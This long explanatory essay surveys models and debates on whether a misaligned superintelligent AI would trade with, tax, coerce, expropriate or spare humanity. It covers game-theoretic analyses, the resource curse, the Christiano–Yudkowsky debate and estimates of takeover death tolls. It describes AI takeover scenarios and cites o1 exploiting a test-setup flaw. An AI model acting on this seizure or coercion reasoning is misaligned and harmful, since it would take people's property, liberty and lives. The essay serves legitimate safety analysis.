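Luck can also decide the outcome. In 52% of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, people got onto a path of lasting growth within ten human generations. In one run shown in detail, five early shocks held back the AI population long enough for people's growing capacity for repair to make helping worthwhile. In another, only one shock came in that period, and the human population shrank towards zero.

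Lo and Zhao describe two ways dependence could fade. If spending on self-repair gives a lineage more protection than spending the same amount on people, the helpful share drops abruptly to zero. Even if AI systems become no better at repairing themselves, their population might grow so large that a fixed number of human repairers can do little for each copy.

People might also stop favouring helpful AI systems. Checking how an AI behaves takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits, so each person is better off leaving it to others. Lo and Zhao treat the willingness to check as an inherited trait that spreads or dies out over human generations. This is the least convincing part of their model, since a government could hire inspectors within months. But people cannot favour helpful AI systems if they do not know who they are working for. On RentAHuman in February, 300 of the 303 tasks were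 labelled "human", including every task posted through the connection built for AI agents.

People could do better by rewarding helpful AI systems in normal times as well, for example with extra chips or money. Every copy in the fastest-growing lineage then helps if

reward × (2s − 1) ≥ c,

where the reward, like c, is a fraction of a copy's normal resources. With people 90% accurate and c at 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. Punishment is riskier. When people judge AI systems imperfectly, heavy penalties can favour those that only appear helpful or that evade the checks. Rewards also work only while people control something that AI systems need and cannot take.

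The model leaves out force. Its people are free to choose which machines to repair, and their influence over AI systems comes from that choice. The valley's AI could post armed drones at the power station and make the mechanics repair whatever it wanted. It would then need to do no more for them than keep them fit to work, unless they could win better terms by refusing to work.

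## Whether a stronger AI would trade, tax or take

An AI that could force the valley's mechanics to work could also seize their tools, their homes and the farms that feed them. The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that it would often gain more by holding back. (This is not the Thompson who replied to Restrepo.)

Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and places no weight on human welfare. Making paperclips takes zinc, and people own the zinc. Thompson uses four games, in which each side picks the move that is best for itself, to describe what the AI would do as people lose the ability to stop it.

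### Punishment and escape

Suppose a government can still punish the AI, and the AI must choose whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can either ignore the theft or take the zinc back and impose a penalty, such as a fine or a limit on the AI's electricity. The AI gains more from stealing than from buying if people ignore the theft, but less if they punish it, so it buys the zinc if it expects punishment.

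People penalize a theft only if imposing the penalty costs them less than the theft would. If a theft would cost them 50 units and the penalty costs 30 to impose, their threat is credible and the AI pays the market price. If the theft would cost them only 20, they would not impose the penalty, so the AI steals.

Thompson compares this with the crime that societies tolerate because preventing all of it would cost too much. An AI could exploit that tolerance by stealing repeatedly. Ten thefts of 20 units would take 200 from people, but they would lose more by punishing any one theft than they would save. To deter later thefts, people would have to punish the early ones at a loss. The game leaves this out because it ends after a single theft.

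Suppose no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. Each year the AI can trade, steal everything, or skim, which means taking a smaller share. People can stay or move part of their production to a rival's area. They stay if the AI skims and leave for good if it steals everything. The AI never trades, because it gains more by skimming. It skims if it is patient enough to prefer a moderate gain every year to one large haul followed by small ones. People then lose some of their zinc each year but keep enough that staying is worthwhile.

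The threat to leave works only if a rival would take less. Thompson suggests that a rival might want less zinc or be more benevolent, but if all the AIs are equally greedy, people have nowhere better to go. People must also be able to take what they need for their work, so the threat could work for the valley's mechanics, who rely on their skills, but not for its farmers, who rely on their fields. Even then, a rival that wanted workers would have little reason to admit the mechanics' elderly parents.

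### The ruler with a stake in its subjects

If people cannot leave, their protection has to come from the AI's interest in what they produce. The economist Mancur Olson called a ruler's stake in its subjects' output an encompassing interest. A ruler with this stake loses output by ruining its subjects. For example, a bandit who rules a village for years, rather than robbing it once and taking everything, gains by leaving the villagers enough to plant the next crop.

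In this game people have no moves. The AI can trade, tax them every year, or seize everything. It never trades, because taxing always pays better. Let S be what it gets from the first seizure, T the yearly tax, and s what it can take in each later year from people who have lost the means or the reason to produce. With a discount factor of δ, taxing is worth T ÷ (1 − δ) to the AI and seizing is worth S + δs ÷ (1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if

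δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s).

The numerator is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of seizing, and the denominator is how far its takings fall after a seizure. If S is 100, T is 20 and s is 5, the threshold is 80 ÷ 95, or about 0.84. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxing at 200 units and seizing at 145, so it taxes. With a discount factor of 0.8, it values taxing at 100 and seizing at 120, so it seizes.

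Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan and can make backups of itself. But even an AI that could live indefinitely might act impatiently if it expected a rival to take the valley from it next year, or if it had an excellent use for 100 units now. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could double in about a year. If the AI's industry grew that fast, one unit invested today would become two by next year, so a unit of tax next year would be worth only half a unit today. The AI would then act as if its discount factor were 0.5, even if it did not mind waiting. With the figures above and a tax that stays at 20, the AI gains more by seizing for as long as it can expect its industry to grow by more than about 19% a year.

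The threshold also suggests that making AI systems short-sighted could backfire. Greenblatt pointed out that an impatient AI has less reason to seize power. But if it came to power anyway, it would have more reason to take everything at once.

The game's standard for avoiding catastrophe is low. People get nothing in return for the tax, and the AI leaves them only enough to keep them producing. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient owner would give slaves food, medical care and education if these raised their output by enough, and would avoid cruelty that reduced it. People would survive under the AI, but it would have no reason to give them anything that didn't raise their output enough to be worth providing.

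### When machines can use the land

Thompson assumes that the AI's income falls once it has ruined the people who produce the zinc. But an AI might put machines on the land it seizes. The following variation, which is not in Thompson's paper, adds this possibility to the model.

Let R be what the machines yield each year after their running costs. R replaces s in the formula, so taxing is the better choice only if δ is at least (S − T) ÷ (S − R). If S is 100 and T is 20, this threshold rises as better machines increase R.

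| Yearly yield from machines | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 0.94 |
| 19 | 0.99 |
| 20 or more | None |

Once R is at least as large as T, seizing is better for the AI at any discount factor, because it gets 100 units immediately and at least as much as the tax in every later year.

Expensive machines would delay this and reverse the effect of patience. Patience protects people while nothing can replace them, but once machines can, a more patient AI is more willing to pay for them. Suppose the machines cost 200 units and yield 25 a year. Seizing then leaves the AI 100 units down in the first year and brings in 5 more than the tax in each later year. The AI keeps taxing if its discount factor is below 0.96 and seizes if it is above.

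This weakens Thompson's main conclusion that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. A patient AI could also seize everything if machines would yield more than taxing people. Thompson expects people to remain worth taxing because of comparative advantage, but comparative advantage does not guarantee that their work is worth more than the land they occupy.

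Even when taxing is its best option, the AI benefits only from keeping people who yield more than they cost. Thompson treats humanity as a single player, but an AI that could deal with groups separately might tax the workers and remove everyone who paid no tax. It would spare the others only if removing them cost more than keeping them, for example because the workers resisted or produced less without their families.

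### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last game, the AI interacts with people only once, perhaps because many AIs weakly control the same territory. Such an AI gains nothing from what people produce later. The game draws on the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

People move first, and can produce either a large surplus or only enough to live on. If there is a surplus, the AI steals it. If there isn't, the AI has little to steal, so it either ignores people or pays them in advance for zinc they will produce later. It pays if

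β × E ≥ I,

where E is its gain from the trade, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and β is its discount factor for the wait. If E is 50 and I is 30, the AI pays when β is at least 0.6. People then keep their side of the bargain, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have. If β is lower, the AI leaves them alone and they live at subsistence.

In this game, a patient AI pays for its zinc, so people do better than they would under taxation, even though Thompson presents the games as getting steadily worse for them. They do better only because the AI can steal goods but cannot force anyone to work. With armed guards, it could order people to produce the zinc without pay and take back any of the advance they had not yet used. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has produced, but with mining robots it could dig up the ore itself.

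Refusing to produce therefore protects people best when the AI needs skill or effort that it cannot compel. For example, threats can make a mechanic tighten bolts, but they may not make the mechanic come up with a better turbine.

An AI that needed nothing from people might still poison their rivers. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, if both sides could agree on terms and enforce them at low cost. But people would need to offer something that the AI wanted and could not take.

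### An economy without trade between people and AI

In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) modelled trade between strong and weak agents and found that it can disappear even if nobody steals. They looked for Nash equilibria, sets of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

In the model, a fixed amount of money circulates among agents, which can be people or AI systems. Each agent spends fixed shares of its money on its own products and on those of every other agent. The benefit a buyer gets from each unit of money spent depends only on who sells the product. All agents want the highest benefit per period in the long run.

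Suppose there are only two agents, Ann and an AI. If Ann spends a share p of her money with the AI, and the AI spends a share q of its money with her, then in the long run

Ann's share of all the money = q ÷ (p + q).

If the AI spends everything with Ann and she buys nothing from it, she ends up with all the money. If she also spends everything with the AI, she has half the money on average, so buying from it is worthwhile only if its products bring her at least twice as much benefit per unit as her own. Cai and colleagues show that the two agents trade in equilibrium only if each can at least double its benefit per unit by buying from the other.

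The next case has two powerful AIs and two people. Both AIs are better suppliers than either person, whoever is buying. The AIs therefore never buy from people, and people never get back the money they spend with them. Someone who regularly spent even 1% of their money on the AIs' products would eventually have none left. In every equilibrium, people trade only with each other and the AIs only with each other, so the AIs bring people no economic benefit.

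This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about money. The total amount is fixed, people cannot buy from the AIs for a while and then stop, and a product that cures a disease today is given no value if it leaves the buyer without money in the long run. People also cannot win customers by lowering their prices.

The model also puts no limit on how much an agent can make for itself. Freedonia bought hotdogs from Sylvania because its own hours were limited. The AIs in the model can make things for themselves without giving up any other work, so they have no opportunity cost and comparative advantage cannot arise. Real AIs would have limited chips and energy, so there would probably be some trade, unlike in the model. Cai and colleagues plan to study a growing money supply, different kinds of products, and agents that also care about the short term.

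Some of the same researchers have since added a discount factor. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, give an example with two people, an AI and a single unit of money. The first person can spend it with the AI for a benefit of 100 and never see it again, or spend it with the second person for a benefit of 5. The second person, who gets more from the first person than from the AI, then spends it back. The first person can therefore gain 5 in every other period, which is worth

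5 ÷ (1 − γ²)

in total, where γ is the discount factor. This exceeds 100 only if γ is above about 0.975. With a γ of 0.9 it is worth 26, so the first person buys from the AI. The second person then loses their only customer. People would need to be very patient, or agree on a rule, to keep their own economy going in this way.

The models reach different results mainly because they make different assumptions about what people produce. Thompson's AI wants something that people produce and would get less of it if it ruined them. The AIs in Cai and colleagues' model can always get something better elsewhere, much like the AI that has machines to put on the land. But that model leaves out land and force, so people can be useless to the AIs and still live as they did before. The valley's residents could not count on living as before, because the AI has other uses for their land and water.

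### Rulers who live on oil

In some countries, the government already gets much of its income from oil or minerals, so it needs its people's work less. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use these countries to predict what will happen when governments and companies can rely on AI instead of workers. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty.

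A government that depends on taxing workers gains by building schools, roads and fair courts, because these make workers more productive. A government that depends on selling oil mainly needs to extract and ship it. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the reason to invest in people even more than oil does. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI and robots might replace. The rulers in this argument are mostly people, at least at first, but an AI ruler would also have to choose whether to invest in people whose work it did not need.

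Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Oil provides about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Corporate taxes, which would include taxes on AI companies, made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

Revenue alone does not determine how a government treats people. Norway and the Congo depend on natural resources to a similar degree. Yet nearly three-quarters of the Congo's people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, according to World Bank figures that Drago and Laine quote, while Norway ranks second in the world on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

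Broader studies only moderately support the resource curse. Dauvin and Guerreiro (2016), in *The Paradox of Plenty*, combined 1,419 estimates from 69 studies of natural resources and economic growth, and found a "soft curse" in developing countries. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, report that most studies also link resource income to worse health and education. But many of these studies compare oil states with countries that have the same income per person. Because oil raises a country's income, they end up comparing a poor country that found oil with one that grew rich in other ways, which makes the oil state look worse. A few studies that avoid this problem find that resources improve people's lives.

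Earlier institutions may explain part of the link between oil and dictatorship. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014, and found initial evidence that oil harms democracy when they did not account for the institutions a country already had. Drago and Laine cite research in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. This fits Norway, which had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. Guyana is a more recent exception. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll conclude that its huge oil discovery has not transformed its politics as the resource curse theory would predict.

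Not all dictators with oil neglect their people. Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s. Each then had a single ruler for decades, and each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty.

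Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers spent oil money on public services because they feared an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them, and hoped to reduce its support. In a comparison of many countries, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in oil states that faced such a threat than in those that did not, over the 15 years after the threat began. Separatist movements did not have this effect. Eibl and Hertog think rulers find it hard to buy off people who want their own country, and usually send in the army instead.

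People can therefore do well under a ruler who does not need their work, if they can vote the ruler out or credibly threaten a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect most plots early and use drones against an uprising. They add that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression once the threat has passed. Eibl and Hertog are more optimistic that concessions would last, because cutting public services gives opponents a cause to rally around. But that deters only a ruler who still has opponents to fear, and the valley's AI might not have any.

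Oil states are also better evidence about whether an AI would support people or ignore them than about whether it would let them live, because oil wells take up little land. A dictator can ignore a village that has no oil under it and lose almost nothing. An AI-run economy that kept expanding would eventually have a use for the village's land, water and sunlight too.

### Living on capital

People whose work nobody needs could still live well if they owned part of the economy. Drago and Laine put Norway's oil fund at more than $300,000 per person. A 3% return could pay each person about $9,000 a year without shrinking the fund. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund, whether or not they have a job.

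People could live on less capital in an economy with high returns. A valley resident who needs 10 units a year to live on must own 200 units at a return of 5%, but only 50 at a return of 20%. But many people own far less than they would need. Drago and Laine warn that once capital matters much more than work, people without it will have no way to improve their position, and today's distribution of power could become permanent. A public fund could give everyone a share, but people would have to set it up while they still controlled the government.

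Even a generous share is useful to its owner only while the AI respects their right to it. An encompassing interest gives the AI a reason to respect the property of people who make it more productive. Suppose farmers who fear seizure produce 40 units a year, and the AI takes half. If it convinced them that it would never take more than 30%, they might dig irrigation channels and produce 80. The AI would then collect 24 units instead of 20. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own powers for this reason, and suggests that an AI might accept a fixed tax schedule or a requirement to follow a legal process before taking anything.

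A pensioner with shares in the battery factory has no such protection, because the factory runs equally well whoever owns it. Suppose the shares earn 10 units a year and the AI takes 3 of them in tax. If it seizes the shares, it gets all 10 every year. In the formula, s is now larger than T, so the AI gains more by seizing at any discount factor. An encompassing interest therefore gives the least protection to people who live entirely on capital, unless the AI needs them to keep saving and investing. It probably would not if it could reinvest its own profits. The pensioner cannot demand payment in advance either, since the factory already exists.

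Courts could protect shareholders for as long as they could enforce their rulings against the AI, but they might miss slow losses. An AI that managed the factory could issue itself new shares without paying for them. If this increased the number of shares by 5% a year, everyone else's stake would halve in about 14 years. A single pensioner might lose too little in any one year to justify a lawsuit, as with the small thefts in Thompson's sanctions game, though thousands of shareholders could sue together.

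Other AIs might defend property rights if they owned property. An AI that seized a pensioner's shares could alarm the AIs that held the rest, and they might refuse to trade with it. But the AIs might instead agree to respect one another's property and ignore people's, especially if competition pushed them to cut every cost. European settlers in the Americas generally upheld one another's land titles while taking land from Native Americans. People's property would probably be safer if they and the AIs held shares in the same funds under the same law, because an AI could not then seize people's property without disturbing other AIs' claims.

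An AI might also respect property because obeying the law was one of its goals. This would protect the pensioner as well as the farmer, since it would not depend on what either could produce.

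## Whether a small concern for people would survive competition

Suppose the valley's AI has robots for every job, no court can enforce the residents' property rights, and nobody can threaten it. The residents' work is then worth nothing to it, and removing them takes little effort. The AI would have reason to keep them only if it valued their survival more than the resources their upkeep takes. Christiano thinks a very small concern for them would often be enough. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that an AI built with today's methods would have any concern of the right kind.

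### Many weak preferences and a low price

Christiano's argument has three premises:

- Sparing people would cost an AI almost nothing, between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach.
- A messy process such as evolution or AI training tends to produce minds with many weak preferences, not a single simple goal.
- With so many preferences, an AI is fairly likely to have at least one that favours the survival of the people who made it.

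If all three are true, the AI has so little to gain by killing people that a slight concern for them would be enough to make it spare them. Christiano says that tiny preferences in either direction would outweigh the extra resources, so a slight dislike would be enough to make it kill them.

The third premise depends on how independent the preferences are. If an AI has 1,000 preferences and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of favouring people's survival, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If the preferences all come from the same source, so that either all of them favour it or none do, the chance is 0.1%.

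Christiano's main evidence is how people behave. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks humanity would devote more than a millionth of its resources to what weaker creatures want, which is at least a thousand times the billionth that an AI might have to give up to spare people.

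Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents that AI training would not repeat. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favours, and they understood others by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, and that AI may have its own causes of kindness, since developers train models to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind. He finds it a stronger counterargument that developers go on training AI as it becomes more capable, whereas evolution shaped people before they were very clever. He agrees that kindness would disappear if it were a serious handicap in training for long enough.

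Humans are a single example, which is weak evidence for any particular probability. But they are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so their kindness is a good reason to doubt estimates very close to zero.

An AI that did not care about people might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. It might meet aliens who cared about people, or suspect that it was in a simulation run by someone who did. Soares answers that whoever offered the reward would have many other uses for their resources. He thinks it plausible that an AI would scan people's brains and keep the scans to sell to aliens, though most people would call that death.

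### Why a low price is no reason to pay

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares a superintelligent AI to Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune. Being able to afford a $77 gift to a stranger doesn't mean Arnault will give it. Even if he spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could make only about 2.2 billion purchases, far fewer than the number possible.

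*If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point with a pile of 41 stones. Anyone could keep such a pile at home for almost nothing, yet hardly anyone does. Most people also don't feed the nearest anthill, though a little sugar would keep it well fed.

These analogies refute the claim that an AI would leave people alone simply because the solar system is large, but not Christiano's argument that the AI would want people to survive, at least slightly. Yudkowsky says the analogy is narrow, and that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to. So both sides can agree that an AI with no concern for people would not give up resources to keep them alive, and that one with enough concern would. They disagree about which kind of AI developers are likely to build.

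In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI could use both the Sun and Earth. It would harvest anything that yielded more energy than harvesting it required, including living things, and if it enclosed the Sun, Earth would freeze. Soares recalls that burning all the living things on a square metre of ground releases about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there. That figure supports Christiano's view that the fuel is a trivial motive, since the Sun and the lost time matter far more.

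But an AI might not want that much energy. Yudkowsky answers that developers train AI to persist at hard problems, and that they would replace any model that settled for a single solar panel. He cites a security test from 2024 in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test's setup, started the program itself and got the answer that way. This is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want all the Sun's light.

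He also argues that if an AI had a hundred different goals, at least one would probably benefit from ever more energy. Christiano's third premise uses the same kind of argument. Both could be right, and the AI would then enclose the Sun but leave a gap for Earth.

### What the AI might prefer to living people

Even if an AI acted on a slight preference about people, they might not end up living freely. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, supposes that an AI has acquired a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a billionth of the universe on it. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous.

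Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature might still want to get rid of parasites that eat their hosts alive. In the same way, an AI that wanted to preserve people might first want to alter them.

Christiano thinks ordinary kindness is easier than this suggests. Someone who tries to help weaker creatures and finds that they hate the help will usually try something else. People can say clearly that they don't want to die, so an AI would not need a complete theory of human values to avoid killing them. The argument partly persuaded Soares, who moved towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing people alive and change them to suit itself.

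Oliver Habryka suggested in the same debate that an AI that thought about kindness for long enough might see no reason to favour the people who happened to be alive over better ones it could create. Christiano replied that few people reason so impartially, and that he doesn't expect humanity to adopt that view after more thought.

Christiano has the better case on whether people would survive, since leaving them alive takes much less understanding than giving them a good future. His argument is weaker on whether their lives would be worth living.

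### Slight concern and slight shares

An AI that prefers people to be alive might still set aside no resources for them. One critic compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. If the two cost the same, the shopper buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

Suppose an AI values each extra star equally, however many it already has, and values people's survival as much as one star. By Ord's figures, a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars if a galaxy has 100 billion. The AI would let people die to avoid the delay, even though it prefers them alive.

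The result changes if the AI values each doubling of its resources equally. Its satisfaction is then ln(R), where R is its resources, plus a weight w if people survive. If sparing people takes a billionth of its resources, ln(R) falls by about a billionth, so the AI spares them as long as w is more than that, however large R is.

Greenblatt replies that by "small motivation" he means being actually willing to give up roughly a billionth of one's resources. He accepts that an AI with only a slight preference might not give up even that much, and that one concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour people. But he thinks many people would not kill a planet of aliens to gain one more galaxy, and that an AI could plausibly have similar scruples.

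The critic added that if small preferences matter, strange ones do too. An AI might want to make Earth as beautiful or as law-abiding as possible, by some standard that excluded people. Greenblatt replied that the AI could usually satisfy such a wish and keep people alive elsewhere with few extra resources.

The critic also pointed out that an AI carrying out a long plan has many opportunities to change its mind. If it had 1,000 opportunities to abandon people and a 99.9% chance of resisting each, people would have only a 37% chance of surviving all of them. This would matter less for an AI that could bind itself to a decision in advance.

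### How many people might die

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25%, and about half of all people would die on average. He defines extinction as everyone being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes their personality so drastically, without their consent, that they become a different person.

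He begins with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AI had no motive to prevent it. He gives an 85% chance that it would have at least a small motive, from its own preferences or from outside rewards. A small motive might still not be enough if the AI were impatient, were racing against rivals, or never got around to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations. He first puts the chance of this failure at 20%, then lowers it to 15% because some AIs might care a lot. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives a 72% chance that the AI has a motive and that it is enough. He raises this slightly because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

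| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Greenblatt's estimate of wider deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| An AI that wants to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The chance of avoiding extinction from all three causes is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%, which is close to his overall figure of 75%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share of people killed is therefore 25% + (75% × 35%), or about 51%.

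The first number, the chance of even slight concern for people, matters most. One reader accepted the argument's structure but put this chance at no more than 10% to 15%. Replacing 85% with 12.5% lowers the chance that concern is both present and sufficient from 72% to about 11%. This guess could account for most of the gap between moderate and extreme forecasts.

These estimates are judgements, because nobody has seen an AI takeover and there is no record of similar events from which to work out how often people survive. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. Someone commenting on Soares's essay guessed that a takeover would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance of killing everyone, but later decided that both outcomes were notably less likely.

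### Few deaths or nearly everyone

An average death toll of 50% could mean that half of humanity is certain to die, or that there is an even chance of everyone or no one dying. Levin, who commented on Greenblatt's estimates, thinks that either almost everyone or almost no one would probably die.

Levin expects people to fight back once they see the oceans starting to boil. They would either stop the AI, or it would wipe them out to end the threat. Societies can also absorb damage up to a point and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army protects civilians until it loses. Levin compares this to air accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are just violent enough to kill only some of the passengers.

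Across all futures, with or without a takeover, Levin estimates a 63% chance that AI kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that people go extinct or only a tiny remnant survives in something like a zoo. If there is a takeover, Levin expects it to kill 89% of people on average.

The argument about collapse is plausible for an early AI that people could still hurt. The air-accident comparison is weaker, because nobody chooses who dies in a crash. An AI could leave one region alone, or move a third of humanity into shelters and stop there. But an AI that chose whom to keep could also bring deaths close to Levin's upper extreme. The AI in the earlier worked example kept 101 million specialists and technicians out of 8 billion people, removing almost 99%.

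Levin also doubts that a misaligned AI would calculate so carefully. Today's models often misbehave because they have lapsed into delusion or a hostile persona, and an AI in that state might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. If so, the fact that keeping people alive takes few resources would protect them less than Christiano's argument implies.

### Why a rival that pays nothing can win

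So far the AI has been free to act on its concern for people. But if it has a rival, spending resources on people can put it behind, as in the earlier example of the AI that paused for a month. This can happen even if AI systems as a group lose almost nothing.

How much the cost of people's upkeep matters in competition depends on whether it grows. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources and double them at regular intervals, but one spends some of its resources on people's upkeep.

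| What the paying AI gives up | Its share of the two AIs' resources after 10 doublings | After 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep that starts at 4% of its industry and stays the same size | 49% | 49% |
| 4% of its new growth every time | 45% | 12% |
| Half of its new growth every time | 5% | Almost none |

A fixed amount of upkeep costs the AI about one percentage point, once. The cost would grow if people demanded a constant share of a growing economy, or if the land they occupied became steadily more valuable.

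A small burden would take a long time to ruin the AI, even if the burden kept growing. Going from today's world energy use to the output of every star in the reachable universe takes about 111 doublings. If the burden took 4% of its growth, the AI supporting people would still have about a tenth of the combined total at the end, which would be plenty to keep them alive.

Rivalry is much more dangerous if the larger AI can destroy the smaller. A lead of 55 to 45 might then decide the outcome, and an AI that expected war might refuse to provide even fixed upkeep for people. The danger is greatest early on, when upkeep takes the largest share of resources. Conflict also gives AIs reasons to kill people. For example, a weak AI might threaten a city to make its government back down, then carry out the threat.

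Competition could therefore stop AIs from sparing people even if every AI cared about them. Each might prefer that all of them spare people, yet keep expanding because it could not trust the others to slow down.

### Gradual disempowerment

Critch and Krueger's scenario of economic displacement shows that this pressure doesn't require a war, or even an AI that seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from the economy to governments and culture. All three have served people partly because they needed people's work and support. As AI replaces that contribution, people lose influence over each, and a loss in one makes it harder to resist losses in the others. For instance, a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who want to regulate those companies.

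The paper argues that this could happen even if each AI did what its owner wanted. An owner who insisted on checking every decision would lose business to one who didn't. The paper also argues that the process could end in extinction, because people need substantial resources to live well, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, said that most people would probably be better off at first, because goods and services would become cheaper and better. Pressure would return once the machine economy had grown so much that land or power was scarce again. A family living on an acre of land might then seem "criminally decadent", because the same acre could support millions of simulated minds that others found more deserving.

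Duvenaud compares people's position to that of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth that industry created. The comparison is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would die, since aristocrats went on collecting rent. Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive argument that people couldn't keep collecting a small rent forever. He still puts the chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%. Like Greenblatt's figures, this is a personal judgement.

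Human workers might not all be replaced gradually. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which firms choose between human and machine workers. In some cases, each firm slowly reduces its share of human workers as AI improves. But if firms already employ only people or only machines, a small improvement in AI can suddenly eliminate all the firms that employ people. Stable employment at those firms would therefore give little warning of job losses.

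*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause in AI development, or a shortage of chips, could leave people with work that machines still couldn't do. This makes the outcome less certain, but progress would have to stop before AI could run the economy alone, and a slowdown of a few years wouldn't be enough.

### An economy without human buyers

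In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, cousin_it (2026) calls it a fallacy to argue, as many do, that an AI-run economy would have to give people money to spend because companies need customers. Producers benefit from what customers give in exchange, not from having their goods taken away. Someone with a lot of food could always find lions to eat it, but the lions would give nothing useful in return.

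Korinek and Juelfs likewise pointed out that machines could produce goods for other machines. Suppose one AI company runs a mine and another builds robots. The mine sells metal to the robot builder and buys robots with the proceeds, and both use what they buy to expand. Every product has a buyer, and no person needs to consume any of them.

In the future cousin_it considers most likely, such companies compete for territory by economic and military means, and the pursuit of growth keeps the economy going. Some companies still have a few people in charge, but competition makes these companies behave like the rest. Everyone else is like the small creatures in a factory-building video game who offer the factory owner twigs to leave their water alone. The owner refuses because other companies will pay more for what the owner can make with the water.

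*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario with a more peaceful route to the same economy. Robots become legal persons in 2030, promise their earnings to charity and soon do most of the world's producing and buying. People become a minority of customers and then of voters. Stock market indices come to depend less on how well people are doing and more on industries in which robots serve robots.

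The argument refutes the claim that an AI-run economy would have to keep people as customers, but it doesn't prove that people would have nothing to spend. The creatures' offer fails because they don't own the water. If people had an enforceable title to the water, they could charge the factory rent, so what happened to them would again depend on property and force.

### What could remove the pressure

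*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition is unlikely to disempower everyone if AI systems are aligned. People would own the machines by default, so the profits would go to them. If AIs earned wages, companies could make so many AIs that wages fell to the cost of running one, and governments could tax anything above that at more than 50%. Honest AI advisers could also warn the few dozen people leading the most important governments and AI companies that they were about to lose control. The essay considers it about ten times more likely that a small group seizes power or that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe than that competition disempowers everyone in this way. A seizure of power by a small group would still be bad for most people, who would depend on the group's goodwill.

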